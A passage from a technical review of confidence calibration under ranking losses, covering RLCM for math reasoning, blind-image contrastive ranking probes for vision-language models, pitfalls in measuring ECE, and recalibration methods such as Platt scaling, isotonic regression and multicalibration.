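| MATH-500 | 89.1% | −0.203 | – | −0.133 |
| AMC | 78.5% | −0.029 | – | −0.050 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.0% | −0.068 | +0.100 | −0.064 |
| AIME 2024 | 49.2% | +0.108 | +0.058 | +0.037 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.0% | +0.195 | +0.171 | +0.117 |

The correctness-only model was underconfident by 0.20 on the easiest set and overconfident by almost as much on the hardest. The gap between its confidence and accuracy averaged nearly zero over the five sets, so comparing overall confidence with overall accuracy would not have revealed either problem. RLCM reduced the largest gaps, but the pattern stayed the same.

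The last two columns also suggest why the margin reward beat the Brier reward. The margin reward gave lower mean confidence on all three sets with results for both, most clearly on OlympiadBench (about 0.50 versus 0.65). The Brier version was overconfident on all three. Lower confidence helped on the two AIME sets but left the model slightly underconfident on OlympiadBench. Part of the margin reward's advantage may therefore come from reducing overconfidence, as with Moon and colleagues' ranking loss for image classifiers. A model that started out underconfident might not benefit.

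Training on squared error did not guarantee calibration on unfamiliar questions either. The larger CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.022 on mathematics problems but 0.399 on obscure factual questions, only 5% of which it answered correctly. Almost all of that error must be overconfidence, because confidence cannot be more than 0.05 below an accuracy of 5%. Its AUROC on those questions was still 0.673.

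These comparisons group questions by dataset, not by whether the objective pushes their confidence down. RLCM's objective does this at unpromising cuts. Wang and colleagues found that RLCM had the lowest ECE at nearly every reasoning length, but they did not report ECE separately for promising and unpromising cuts. A model could be well calibrated at a given length while being underconfident at the unpromising cuts and overconfident at the promising ones.

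## Does confidence stay calibrated on the inputs a ranking loss is meant to penalise?

Confidence does not reliably stay calibrated on these inputs. In the most detailed test, which used models that answer questions about images, a ranking loss lowered confidence on answers that did not seem to depend on the image. Confidence on these answers had been too high. Afterwards it was too low for three of the four models whose published results allow the calculation, although the error was usually smaller. Some of the other evidence for good calibration on such answers comes from groups that cannot test it.

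### Blind-image contrastive ranking

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image without using the image. For example, it may say that a banana in a photograph is yellow because most bananas are yellow. Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that an ordinary probe cannot recognise such answers because it is never trained on the model's activations without the image. Their method, blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR), adds these activations to the probe's training data.

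The frozen model processes each training question twice, once with the real image and once with a solid black image of the same size. The probe, a small neural network, turns the final layer's activations at the last prompt token into a confidence score for each version, using the same weights for both. After training, it scores new questions with the real image only, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary probe.

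The training loss has three parts:

weighted log loss + β · Brier score + λ · ranking loss

Log loss and the Brier score compare the real-image score with the outcome. The ranking loss averages

max(0, γ − (p_real − p_black))

over the questions that the model answered correctly, where γ is the margin. The ranking loss leaves out wrong answers, because they are wrong whether or not the model used the image. The search for settings gave an average ranking weight λ between 0.07 and 0.20, depending on the model, and an average margin between 0.09 and 0.17.

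Strictly speaking, the penalised inputs are questions with a blacked-out image. The benchmark grades only answers to real images, so it cannot measure calibration on black ones. This matters little in practice, since users rarely ask about a black image. Checking calibration on questions about real images that the model answers without using the image is more useful, because the method is meant to lower confidence on these.

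### Why the gradient cancels when the model ignores the image

If a model ignores the image completely, the real and black images produce identical activations, and the probe gives both the same score. The ranking loss for that question is γ, the same as for any tied pair. But its gradient for any weight w of the probe is

−(∂p_real/∂w − ∂p_black/∂w) = 0

because the two terms are the same function evaluated at the same point. No change in the weights can separate two identical inputs. The ranking loss therefore has no direct effect on exactly the questions it was designed for. It can reach them only through other questions whose black-image activations look similar. (This derivation and the example below are original.)

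Suppose the activations have two features, one that carries information from the image and one that is always 1. The probe multiplies them by weights of 0.5 and 1 to get the log-odds, and the margin is 0.2. The model uses the image for question 1 and ignores it for question 2. The table shows the effect of one training step of size 1 on the ranking loss for both questions.

| Question | Image | Activations | Score before | Score after |
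|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real | (1, 1) | 0.818 | 0.832 |
| 1 | Black | (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | Real | (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | Black | (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.722 |

Question 2 contributes nothing to the gradient step. The gradient from question 1 is −0.149 for the first weight and +0.047 for the second, so the weights become 0.649 and 0.953. Question 2's score still falls, because its real-image activations match the black-image activations of question 1.

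Whether this makes the score more accurate depends on how often the model is right on questions like the second one, which the ranking loss does not measure. If the model answers 90% of them correctly, a score of 0.731 was already too low. Log loss and the Brier score push such scores back up, but only for the kinds of question in the training data.

In a real model the two sets of activations are never identical. The gradient shrinks as they become more alike, so the direct effect is weakest where the model uses the image least.

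### Average results and the effect of each loss term

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes for five open models with between 4.5 and 27 billion active parameters, using 20,000 questions from GQA, a dataset about everyday photographs. The test set had about 30,500 questions, of which 12,568 were new GQA questions and the rest came from six datasets not used in training. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 342 of 348 sampled answers.

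The most useful comparison is with P(I Know), a probe that reads the same activations and had the same search budget but was trained on weighted log loss alone. The table gives results for P(I Know) first, then for BICR.

| Model | ECE (%) | Brier score (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.54 → 8.91 | 17.99 → 17.40 | 77.19 → 80.14 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 10.81 → 5.65 | 19.87 → 18.16 | 77.32 → 78.94 |
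| InternVL3.5-14B | 10.83 → 7.90 | 20.16 → 19.04 | 73.78 → 76.39 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 8.50 → 6.02 | 19.26 → 17.90 | 78.49 → 81.11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.88 → 6.98 | 19.86 → 19.56 | 76.08 → 76.56 |
| Average | 9.31 → 7.09 | 19.43 → 18.41 | 76.57 → 78.63 |

BICR improved AUROC on every model and ECE on every model except Qwen. But it adds both a ranking loss and a Brier term, so separating their effects requires an ablation, which removes one part of the loss at a time. The last column of the next table combines the published mean scores for right and wrong answers with the models' overall accuracy of 63.6%.

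| Training loss | ECE (%) | AUROC (%) | Mean score, right answers | Mean score, wrong answers | Mean score, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 7.09 | 78.63 | 70.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| Without the Brier term | 8.48 | 78.02 | 68.2% | 39.3% | 57.7% |
| Without the ranking loss | 8.13 | 75.31 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| Weighted log loss only | 9.15 | 75.25 | 71.0% | 47.3% | 62.4% |

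The ranking loss accounts for nearly all of the gain in AUROC. It lowered scores on wrong answers by 7.6 points and on right answers by only 2.0, which made the two easier to separate.

The ranking loss has a smaller and less consistent effect on calibration. Removing it raised average ECE by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, but lowered Qwen's ECE from 8.9% to 4.9%. The ranking loss probably also harmed Qwen's calibration in the version trained without the Brier term. The published Qwen ECE for that version is identical to the five-model average, which looks like a copying error. The average and the results for the other four models imply that Qwen's ECE was about 11.7%, compared with 7.3% for log loss alone.

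The size of the AUROC gain is also uncertain for LLaVA. The version with only log loss should match P(I Know), and on four models it nearly does, but on LLaVA its AUROC is 72.2%, five points lower. BICR's gain on LLaVA is therefore 1.6 points over P(I Know) and 6.7 points over the version with only log loss.

Without the ranking loss, mean confidence was 63.8% and accuracy was 63.6%. With the ranking loss, mean confidence was about four points below accuracy, yet ECE improved. It could improve because overconfidence and underconfidence had cancelled out in the original average. Without the ranking loss, accuracy on answers with scores between 0.6 and 0.9 was 8 to 11 percentage points lower than their scores implied, and the ranking loss cut this gap to between 2 and 3 points.

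Low confidence scores were too low with or without the ranking loss. Among answers that scored below 0.1, 21% were right without the loss and 23% with it. The ranking loss moved more answers into this underconfident range. The share scoring below 0.1 rose from 1.9% to 4.1%, and the share scoring below 0.5 rose from about 33% to 40%.

### Replacing the black image

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried four replacements for the black image on Qwen: a white image, random noise, a heavily blurred copy of the original and a copy with its pixels shuffled. AUROC fell from 0.80 to between 0.68 and 0.72. They conclude that the replacement should contain as little information as possible.

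This comparison may be unreliable. A probe trained with log loss alone reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the same model, and the four probes trained with the ranking loss did much worse. That gap is surprising because the search could set the ranking weight as low as 0.01, which would have almost switched the ranking loss off.

The other published measures suggest that someone reversed the labels. One of them, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.51 to 0.54 for the four replacements. Qwen answered 69% of the test questions correctly, so random scores would give about 0.69 if right answers are the class to detect and 0.31 if wrong answers are. If wrong answers are the class to detect, 0.51 to 0.54 would be normal for an AUROC near 0.7.

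The F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5, also suggests a reversal. The probe trained with white images classified 69% of answers correctly. If right answers were the positive class, its F1 score would have to be at least 0.71, but the published value is 0.37. If the reversal also affected training, the ranking loss acted on wrong answers instead of right ones, and the experiment cannot show which image works best.

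### Is the calibration gain just a downward shift?

The next table splits the results by dataset, averaged over the five models, and again gives P(I Know), then BICR. It leaves out the smallest dataset, which has only 60 questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object in the photograph?) | 86% | 3.8 → 7.2 | 83.9 → 83.5 |
| GQA (everyday photographs) | 64% | 4.9 → 9.6 | 76.2 → 76.6 |
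| GMAI-MMBench (medical images) | 47% | 20.1 → 14.5 | 63.8 → 62.5 |
| MME-Finance (financial charts) | 39% | 24.8 → 17.1 | 69.2 → 67.4 |
| MMMU-Pro (college problems, 4 options) | 36% | 32.6 → 15.2 | 58.3 → 59.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (college problems, 10 options) | 27% | 41.3 → 19.5 | 58.8 → 59.3 |

ECE nearly doubled on new questions from GQA, the training dataset. It rose on all five models, including from 5.7% to 11.7% on Qwen and from 4.8% to 11.1% on InternVL. These questions should be the easiest to calibrate because they most closely resemble the training data.

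The increase seems to come from confidence scores that are too low. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the share of GQA answers with confidence above 0.5 fell from about 69% to 56% on Qwen, and from about 71% to 57% on InternVL. Qwen answered 69% of the GQA questions correctly, and InternVL answered 68%.

On the four harder datasets, every estimator was overconfident on average across the models. A downward shift in scores would improve calibration there and harm it on GQA, so it explains the direction of the observed changes. The shift cannot be the same for every question, however, because lowering all log-odds by one constant would leave AUROC unchanged, and AUROC over the whole test set rose by two points.

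A shift in scores that varies by dataset fits the results better. Averaged over the six datasets, AUROC within each dataset was 68.4% for P(I Know) and 68.1% for BICR, so BICR was no better at separating right and wrong answers within a dataset. Its gain over the whole test set must come mostly from comparisons between datasets. BICR lowers scores more on datasets where the models often fail, so a right answer about a photograph more often outranks a wrong answer to a college problem. The gain is useful if a system receives a mixture of questions, but it is weak evidence that the probe can identify which answers ignored the image. On medical images and financial charts, where the image should matter a lot, AUROC within the dataset fell slightly.

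Low scores alone can greatly reduce ECE when a model is usually wrong, as DeepSeek was on the ten-option college problems. It answered only 11% of them correctly, and BICR cut ECE from 43.1% to 14.9% even though its AUROC was 43.0%, which means wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. On medical images, DeepSeek's scores seem to have fallen too far. It answered 37% of these questions correctly, but the share of answers scoring above 0.5 dropped from about 26% to 5%, and ECE rose from 8.7% to 18.1%.

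When a confidence estimator is overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others, a single recalibration map cannot correct both groups, so each needs its own.

### Answers that stay the same when the image changes

To test more directly for answers that do not depend on the image, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the image in each test question with a random natural image and checked whether the first token of the model's answer changed. The token stayed the same for 30% to 63% of questions, with Gemma lowest and DeepSeek highest. None of the probes were trained on swapped images, so the test does not just repeat BICR's training task.

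Calculating the signed calibration gap requires the accuracy on these unchanged answers, which the published mean scores and ECEs determine quite closely. The signed gap cannot exceed ECE in magnitude, so accuracy must lie within one ECE of the mean score. On Qwen, BICR has a mean score of 69.0% and an ECE of 4.5 points, so accuracy is at most 73.5%. InternalInspector, a larger probe that reads all of the model's layers, has a mean score of 81.0% and an ECE of 7.5 points, so accuracy is at least 73.5%. Together, these bounds put accuracy at about 73.5%.

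The table gives the results of the same reasoning for seven of the eight estimators in the experiment, with gaps in percentage points. It omits the eighth, which averages scores over reworded questions and whose figures for LLaVA contradict the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean score, P(I Know) | Mean score, BICR | Gap, P(I Know) | Gap, BICR | ECE, P(I Know) → BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
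| Qwen | 73.5% | 80.5% | 69.0% | +7.0 | −4.5 | 7.6 → 4.5 |
| LLaVA | about 64% | 76.6% | 68.9% | about +12 | about +5 | 12.6 → 5.1 |
| InternVL | 67–69% | 74.4% | 62.5% | +5 to +8 | −4 to −7 | 9.4 → 6.7 |
| Gemma | 71–73% | 75.6% | 66.3% | +2 to +5 | −5 to −7 | 4.8 → 7.0 |

P(I Know) was overconfident on all four models. BICR was underconfident on three of them and still overconfident on LLaVA. ECE fell on Qwen, LLaVA and InternVL, so confidence was closer to accuracy on those models, even where the error changed direction. On Gemma, BICR replaced P(I Know)'s small overestimate with a larger underestimate. On Qwen, BICR's ECE equals the size of its signed gap, so no bin was overconfident, apart from rounding.

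The class weights in the log loss may also have affected these scores. At the minimum of the weighted loss on Qwen's training data, every log-odds estimate would be 1.24 too low, so a true probability of 77% would be estimated as about 50%. P(I Know) was overconfident despite these weights, so its training evidently did not reach that minimum.

The ranking loss is the most likely reason BICR scored lower than P(I Know). In the ablation, it lowered mean scores by four or five points, while the Brier term raised them by one or two. The weights cannot by themselves explain the difference, because both probes use them.

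### What an unchanged first token means

The unchanged answers were about as accurate as other answers, or more accurate. On Qwen, 73.5% of them were correct, compared with 68.7% for all test questions. On Gemma the figures were at least 71% and 63%, while on LLaVA and InternVL the unchanged answers were about as accurate as the rest. Calibration therefore did not require lower scores for this group than for other answers.

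One problem is that the test compares only the first token. InternVL's answers averaged 26 words, and two long answers can begin with the same word and then differ completely.

The test also misclassifies some answers to questions about whether an object is present. If the question is whether there is a spoon in the image, and there is none, a random replacement image will usually contain no spoon either. A model that looks carefully at both images will answer "no" twice, which the test counts as ignoring the image. Questions about whether an object is present make up almost 30% of the test set, and the correct answer to half of them is "no". The group probably mixes answers that ignore the image with answers that use it properly, so the gaps in the table are only a rough measure of calibration on the intended inputs.

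### Brier scores on the unchanged answers

Khanmohammadi and colleagues rely mainly on the Brier score for this group. They compared BICR with seven other estimators on five models, and BICR's score was significantly better in 31 of the 35 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on Gemma. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, but most of the differences were large enough that a correction would not matter.

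Fifteen of the comparisons were with prompting-only methods, which performed poorly throughout the benchmark. The comparison with P(I Know) was closer. BICR's Brier score was lower on Qwen (0.143 against 0.157), LLaVA (0.169 against 0.191) and InternVL (0.187 against 0.198), but higher on Gemma (0.164 against 0.158).

Better discrimination may account for part of these improvements. AUROC on the unchanged answers rose from 0.807 to 0.835 on Qwen, from 0.806 to 0.818 on LLaVA and from 0.745 to 0.769 on InternVL. On Gemma it was almost the same, at 0.806 and 0.803.

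Khanmohammadi and colleagues also argue that the calibration advantage is concentrated in this group, as it should be if the ranking loss works as intended. The Brier scores do not support this. Across these four models, BICR improved on P(I Know) by an average of about 0.010 on the unchanged answers and 0.009 on the whole test set. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the analysis of unchanged answers first averaged each question's scores over five training runs. Still, if the advantage were concentrated in this group, the difference should have been clearer.

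### Groups chosen by their outcomes

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also examined a smaller group of unchanged answers that were wrong and had a first-token probability above 0.8 (1,121 to 4,108 answers per model). BICR had the lowest mean score and the lowest Brier score on four of the five models. They interpret this as evidence that the ranking loss lowers confidence where the model is confidently wrong and does not use the image.

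The result shows that BICR gives these errors low confidence scores, but it cannot show that the scores are calibrated. Every answer in the group is wrong, so accuracy is zero and the Brier score is the average squared confidence. Lower confidence therefore always improves the Brier score, and an estimator that gave every answer zero confidence would get the best Brier score. On LLaVA, the best estimator on this group was a prompting method whose confidence scores were close to zero. It had the worst Brier score of all eight estimators when the right answers were included.

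Scoring an estimator only on wrong answers can be misleading. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of questions. One estimator gives every question 0.8, which is perfectly calibrated, and another gives every question 0.3. On the wrong answers alone, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.09, and since lower is better, the second estimator looks much better. On the whole group, the scores are 0.16 and 0.41.

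The same problem arises in reverse if researchers keep only the right answers, since a higher score is then always better. To test calibration, they need to compare the mean score with the accuracy on a group they can identify before grading, such as questions with a blurred image or on an unfamiliar topic. The outlier-exposure experiments on image classifiers did not make this comparison.

### Small groups

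Even a properly chosen group can be too small to measure calibration reliably. LLaVA-in-the-Wild, the dataset missing from the earlier table, has only 60 open-ended questions. On it, BICR's average ECE was 24% and InternalInspector's was 23%.

Much of this could be chance. If six answers each have a 50% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 50% by 16 percentage points on average. An estimator that spreads 60 answers evenly over ten bins has six in each, so its expected ECE is about 13% even if it is perfectly calibrated. A one-point difference between two estimators is therefore no evidence here that either is better calibrated.

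*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that measured ECE is, on average, at least as large as the true calibration error of the binned scores. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, the estimate's bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also warns against using many bins on a small sample.

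Using very few bins can hide real calibration errors, because large errors within a bin can cancel. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, with unlimited data, binned ECE never exceeds the true ECE, and gives a two-bin example in which binned ECE is far below the true value of 0.5. A small group can therefore look badly calibrated by chance with ten bins, or well calibrated with two despite large errors.

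The signed gap is less noisy because it compares only two averages and needs no bins. For 60 answers with a 50% chance of being right, its expected size from chance alone is about 5 points, compared with 13 for ECE over ten bins. It can still miss errors that cancel within the group. The groups of unchanged answers are large enough to avoid most of these problems. The smallest has 8,980 answers, so chance would add only about one point to its ECE.

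## How can the calibration damage be prevented or repaired?

A developer can usually repair scores that are too high, too low or too spread out by fitting a map from scores to probabilities on held-out data. One map cannot fix scores that are too high for some kinds of question and too low for others, so each kind needs its own correction. Developers of click predictors have also designed ranking losses that agree with the true probabilities, which leaves less to repair.

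### Three recalibration methods

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a constant T, chosen to minimise log loss on graded answers that the estimator did not train on. A T above 1 moves scores towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away. A score of exactly 50% has log-odds of zero, so temperature scaling cannot change it.

Platt scaling also adds a constant:

new log-odds = α + β · old log-odds

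*From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, a study of missed dental appointments, uses this form for its main analysis because it is simple and preserves the ranking.

Suppose a ranking loss has stretched the confidences of groups A and B to 0.90 and 0.50, while their true accuracies are 80% and 60%. The best temperature, 1.58, corrects A to 0.80 but leaves B at 0.50, so ECE falls only from 0.10 to 0.05. Platt scaling with α = 0.41 and β = 0.45 corrects both. It can also supply the constant missing from scores trained with the logistic ranking loss, and the factor of two missing from those trained with the exponential loss.

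With many groups, two numbers may not be enough. Isotonic regression finds the map with the lowest squared error among all maps that never decrease. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes the usual algorithm. It sorts the answers by score and starts with each answer's outcome as its probability. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups and gives them their average, and repeats this until no probability is out of order. The table applies the algorithm to the five answers used earlier to explain AUROC.

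| Score | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After two merges | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Temperature scaling of a single confidence score and Platt scaling with a positive β both keep the scores in the same order and create no ties. Isotonic regression never reverses two scores but often ties them. Here the ties raise AUROC from 4/6 to 5/6, because two misordered pairs now count as half right. On new answers, ties can also lower AUROC by tying pairs that were in the right order.

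The example also shows how isotonic regression can overfit. The top answer happened to be right, so every new answer scoring 0.9 or more gets a confidence of 100%. If even one of those answers is wrong, log loss becomes infinite.

### Ranking first, then fitting probabilities

In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) proposed training only for ranking and then applying isotonic regression. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the original scores, so they argue that the first stage should aim for the best order. If the ranking is perfect, all answers with the same score have the same true probability of being right. With unlimited data, isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of answers at that score that are right, which equals that probability.

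The ranker was a weighted sum of features, trained with the logistic loss on pairs. The method can recover the true probabilities whenever they increase with some weighted sum of the features, whereas logistic regression also requires the increase to follow the S-shaped logistic curve.

The table gives the Brier score and AUROC, in that order, on two datasets, and the profit from a simulated charity mailing on a third. The combined loss adds a ranking term to an ordinary loss and does not use isotonic regression.

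| Method | Hospital follow-up errors | GCAT | Mailing profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0458 / 0.707 | 0.0579 / 0.984 | $13,338 |
| Logistic regression, then isotonic | 0.0461 / 0.707 | 0.0423 / 0.984 | $12,862 |
| Combined loss | 0.0461 / 0.705 | 0.0557 / 0.983 | $13,250 |
| Ranking loss, then isotonic | 0.0460 / 0.708 | 0.0419 / 0.983 | $13,671 |

Training with a ranking loss and then calibrating gave accurate probabilities, but the ranking loss contributed little. On GCAT, isotonic regression improved logistic regression's Brier score by 0.0156. Switching to the ranking loss improved it by another 0.0004, well within the reported uncertainty of about 0.002. The ranking loss had a clearer advantage in mailing profit, but that result comes from a single test set.

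Recalibration can repair severe damage. When Bai and colleagues trained search models on the softmax ranking loss alone, ECE on Web30K was 0.550 and log loss was 23.8. Platt scaling reduced these to 0.133 and 0.610 without changing the ranking. A model trained on log loss alone still did slightly better.

Survival models need a different kind of map because they predict a whole curve for each patient. In *Conformalized Survival Distributions*, Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024) take the time at which each patient's predicted survival falls to a given level, such as 50%. They then shift that time by the same amount for every patient, choosing the amount from errors on held-out patients. This preserves the order of the predicted median survival times, and therefore the concordance based on them.

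### What one map cannot correct

Suppose two equally common groups of questions both get a confidence of 0.85, but the model is right on 80% of the first and 90% of the second. Any map based on the score alone must give both groups the same new value.

| New confidence | Gap, first group | Gap, second group | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for both | 0 | −0.10 | 0.1300 |
| 0.85 for both | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1275 |
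| 0.90 for both | +0.10 | 0 | 0.1300 |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.1250 |

Overall ECE is already zero, so the best single map leaves the scores unchanged, and an ordinary calibration check would not detect the problem. A separate map for each group corrects both groups' scores and raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.60, because the groups no longer tie. BICR needed this kind of correction because its scores were too low on everyday photographs and too high on college problems.

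A map can also use the input's features without dividing inputs into groups. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, train a neural network to do this for video search at Kuaishou. (This is not the Bai team that studied the softmax loss.) For inputs with the same features, a higher original score always gives a higher probability. The network can reorder inputs with different features, which a single increasing map cannot do.

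### Overlapping groups

Fitting one map per group works only if each input belongs to one group, as *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out. A question can be both mathematical and long, and the maps for those two groups may give it different confidence scores.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires an estimator to be approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. The algorithm looks for a group and a score level where confidence differs from accuracy, adjusts the confidence of those answers, and repeats.

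For example, suppose an estimator gives every question a confidence of 0.70. The list contains mathematical questions, long questions and all questions. The four types of question in the table are equally common, and the model's accuracy on them is 50%, 70%, 70% and 90%. Each step corrects the error with the largest product of group size and squared gap, breaking ties arbitrarily.

| Answers corrected | Their accuracy | Long and mathematical | Mathematical only | Long only | Neither |
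|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mathematical, scored 0.70 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All, scored 0.70 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long, scored 0.60 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mathematical, scored 0.60 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long, scored 0.80 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All, scored 0.80 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

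The second correction temporarily worsens the confidence estimates for long-only questions, but every step reduces the overall squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrating an existing predictor increases its squared error very little, if at all, and that large changes to its predictions improve them.

One of the method's two main requirements is that the system can tell which groups a new input belongs to before anyone knows the outcome. This allows groups such as "questions about medicine" but rules out "questions the model gets wrong".

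The second is enough graded data in every group. If a group contains 100 graded answers and the model is right on about 80% of them, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the 5-point gaps in the two-group example. Dividing the answers evenly among ten score levels raises the standard error to about 13 points at each level. In the guarantee that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the data needed by about 2.8, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45. Adding more groups of the same size requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

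### Multicalibration for language models

Questions to a language model do not come with group labels. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) creates groups in two ways. It clusters prompts with similar numerical representations, and it has the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics. The second method gives groups that people can understand, but it needs extra model calls for every new prompt.

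The original algorithm tends to overfit because it can correct very small sets of answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore corrected all of a group's answers above or below a given score, instead of those at one score level. They also replaced each constant correction with a Platt-style one. They stopped when the next set was too small or when error on separate validation data no longer fell.

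The table gives Brier scores averaged over four language models, using the clustered groups. The single map has the form of Platt scaling but is fitted to minimise squared error.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Single map | Original multicalibration | Modified multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
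| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The single map achieved nearly all of the improvement. The modified algorithm lowered the Brier score by at most another 0.004, and the original algorithm did worse than the single map on every dataset.

The benefit is clearer within groups. Detommaso and colleagues measured the average squared calibration gap on 16 MMLU topics, using groups based on the yes-or-no questions instead of the topics. The modified algorithm had a smaller error than the single map on all 16 topics, although many differences were tiny. On security questions, the error was 0.024 instead of 0.038. The algorithm's guarantees apply only to prompts that resemble the calibration data, so a new kind of question can still get badly calibrated scores.

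### A softmax loss that agrees with log loss

Much of the work on preventing the damage comes from click prediction. A platform estimates the value of showing an advertisement by multiplying the advertiser's bid per click by the predicted click probability, so an incorrect probability can change which advertisement wins.

Bai and colleagues changed the softmax ranking loss so that it no longer conflicts with log loss. The usual softmax loss turns each document's score s into a share of the total, eˢ/Σeˢ, and fits these shares to the documents' shares of the total true probability. The two losses conflict because the true log-odds, which minimize log loss, do not give the correct shares.

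The new loss, called regression-compatible ranking, calculates the shares from the predicted probabilities q instead:

share of document i = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

The true probabilities now give the correct shares, so they minimise both losses. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, predicting 0.4 and 0.3 gives the same ranking loss because their ratio is the same, so log loss is still needed to determine their actual values.

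The table compares this mixture with two alternatives. Each cell gives NDCG@10, log loss and ECE.

| Dataset | Log loss alone | Softmax loss, then Platt scaling | Log loss + compatible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K | 0.463 / 0.600 / 0.122 | 0.458 / 0.610 / 0.133 | 0.468 / 0.603 / 0.128 |
| Yahoo | 0.685 / 0.430 / 0.181 | 0.699 / 0.504 / 0.196 | 0.705 / 0.419 / 0.155 |
| Istella | 0.656 / 0.061 / 0.028 | 0.684 / 0.063 / 0.025 | 0.690 / 0.063 / 0.024 |

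The new mixture had the best ranking on all three datasets. It also beat the earlier mixture of log loss and softmax loss on every measure in the table. Bai and colleagues selected both mixtures by NDCG@10, so different selection measures do not explain the difference in calibration.

On YouTube search data, the earlier mixture increased log loss by 0.13% relative to training with log loss alone, and the compatible one increased it by 0.03%. Both improved ranking by similar amounts. In a live test, the compatible version raised the search click rate by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

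### Two scores for each input

Sheng and colleagues resolve the same conflict by giving each advertisement two scores, c for a click and n for no click. Their method is called JRC, for joint optimisation of ranking and calibration. The predicted click probability depends on the difference between the scores:

probability of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − n)))

Log loss trains this probability. The ranking loss compares the c score of each clicked advertisement with the c scores of other advertisements in the same context, such as one user's session. It also compares the n score of each advertisement the user did not click with the n scores of the others in that context.

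With two scores, both losses can reach their minimum at the true probabilities. For advertisements with click probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the ranking loss is lowest when c equals ln 0.8 and ln 0.6, and n equals ln 0.2 and ln 0.4, apart from added constants. The differences c − n are then 1.39 and 0.41, which are the true log-odds. (This derivation is original. Sheng and colleagues justify the method by treating the scores as a model of how often each kind of advertisement and outcome occur together.)

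The table gives AUROC, then ECE. For Alibaba's own data, AUROC compares only advertisements shown to the same user.

| Dataset | Log loss alone | Log loss + pairwise loss | JRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu | 0.7620 / 0.0042 | 0.7644 / 0.0068 | 0.7649 / 0.0065 |
| Taobao | 0.8723 / 0.0217 | 0.8740 / 0.0145 | 0.8765 / 0.0120 |
| Alibaba | 0.6642 / 0.0021 | 0.6673 / 0.0024 | 0.6705 / 0.0018 |

JRC gave the best rankings on all three datasets, but on Avazu its ECE was higher than with log loss alone. On Alibaba's data, it improved ECE only when the ranking loss compared advertisements within a session. Comparing all advertisements in a training batch raised ECE to 0.0029. Even the best version predicted about 10% more clicks than occurred, compared with 12% for log loss alone. In a live test, JRC increased the click rate by 4.4%.

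### Using a teacher's probabilities

The basic logistic and hinge losses that Lyu and colleagues propose for advertising auctions reward exaggerated gaps. To remove this reward, they first train a separate model, the teacher, to estimate click probabilities. If all bids are equal, the new loss for a pair is

max(0, tᵢ − tⱼ) · max(0, σ(qⱼ − qᵢ))

where t is the teacher's probability, q is the new model's and σ is a scaling constant. The loss is positive only when the new model reverses the teacher's order. If the teacher gives 0.8 and 0.6, predictions of 0.71 and 0.70 have zero loss, and so do predictions of 0.9 and 0.1. Widening a gap that is already in the right direction therefore brings no benefit.

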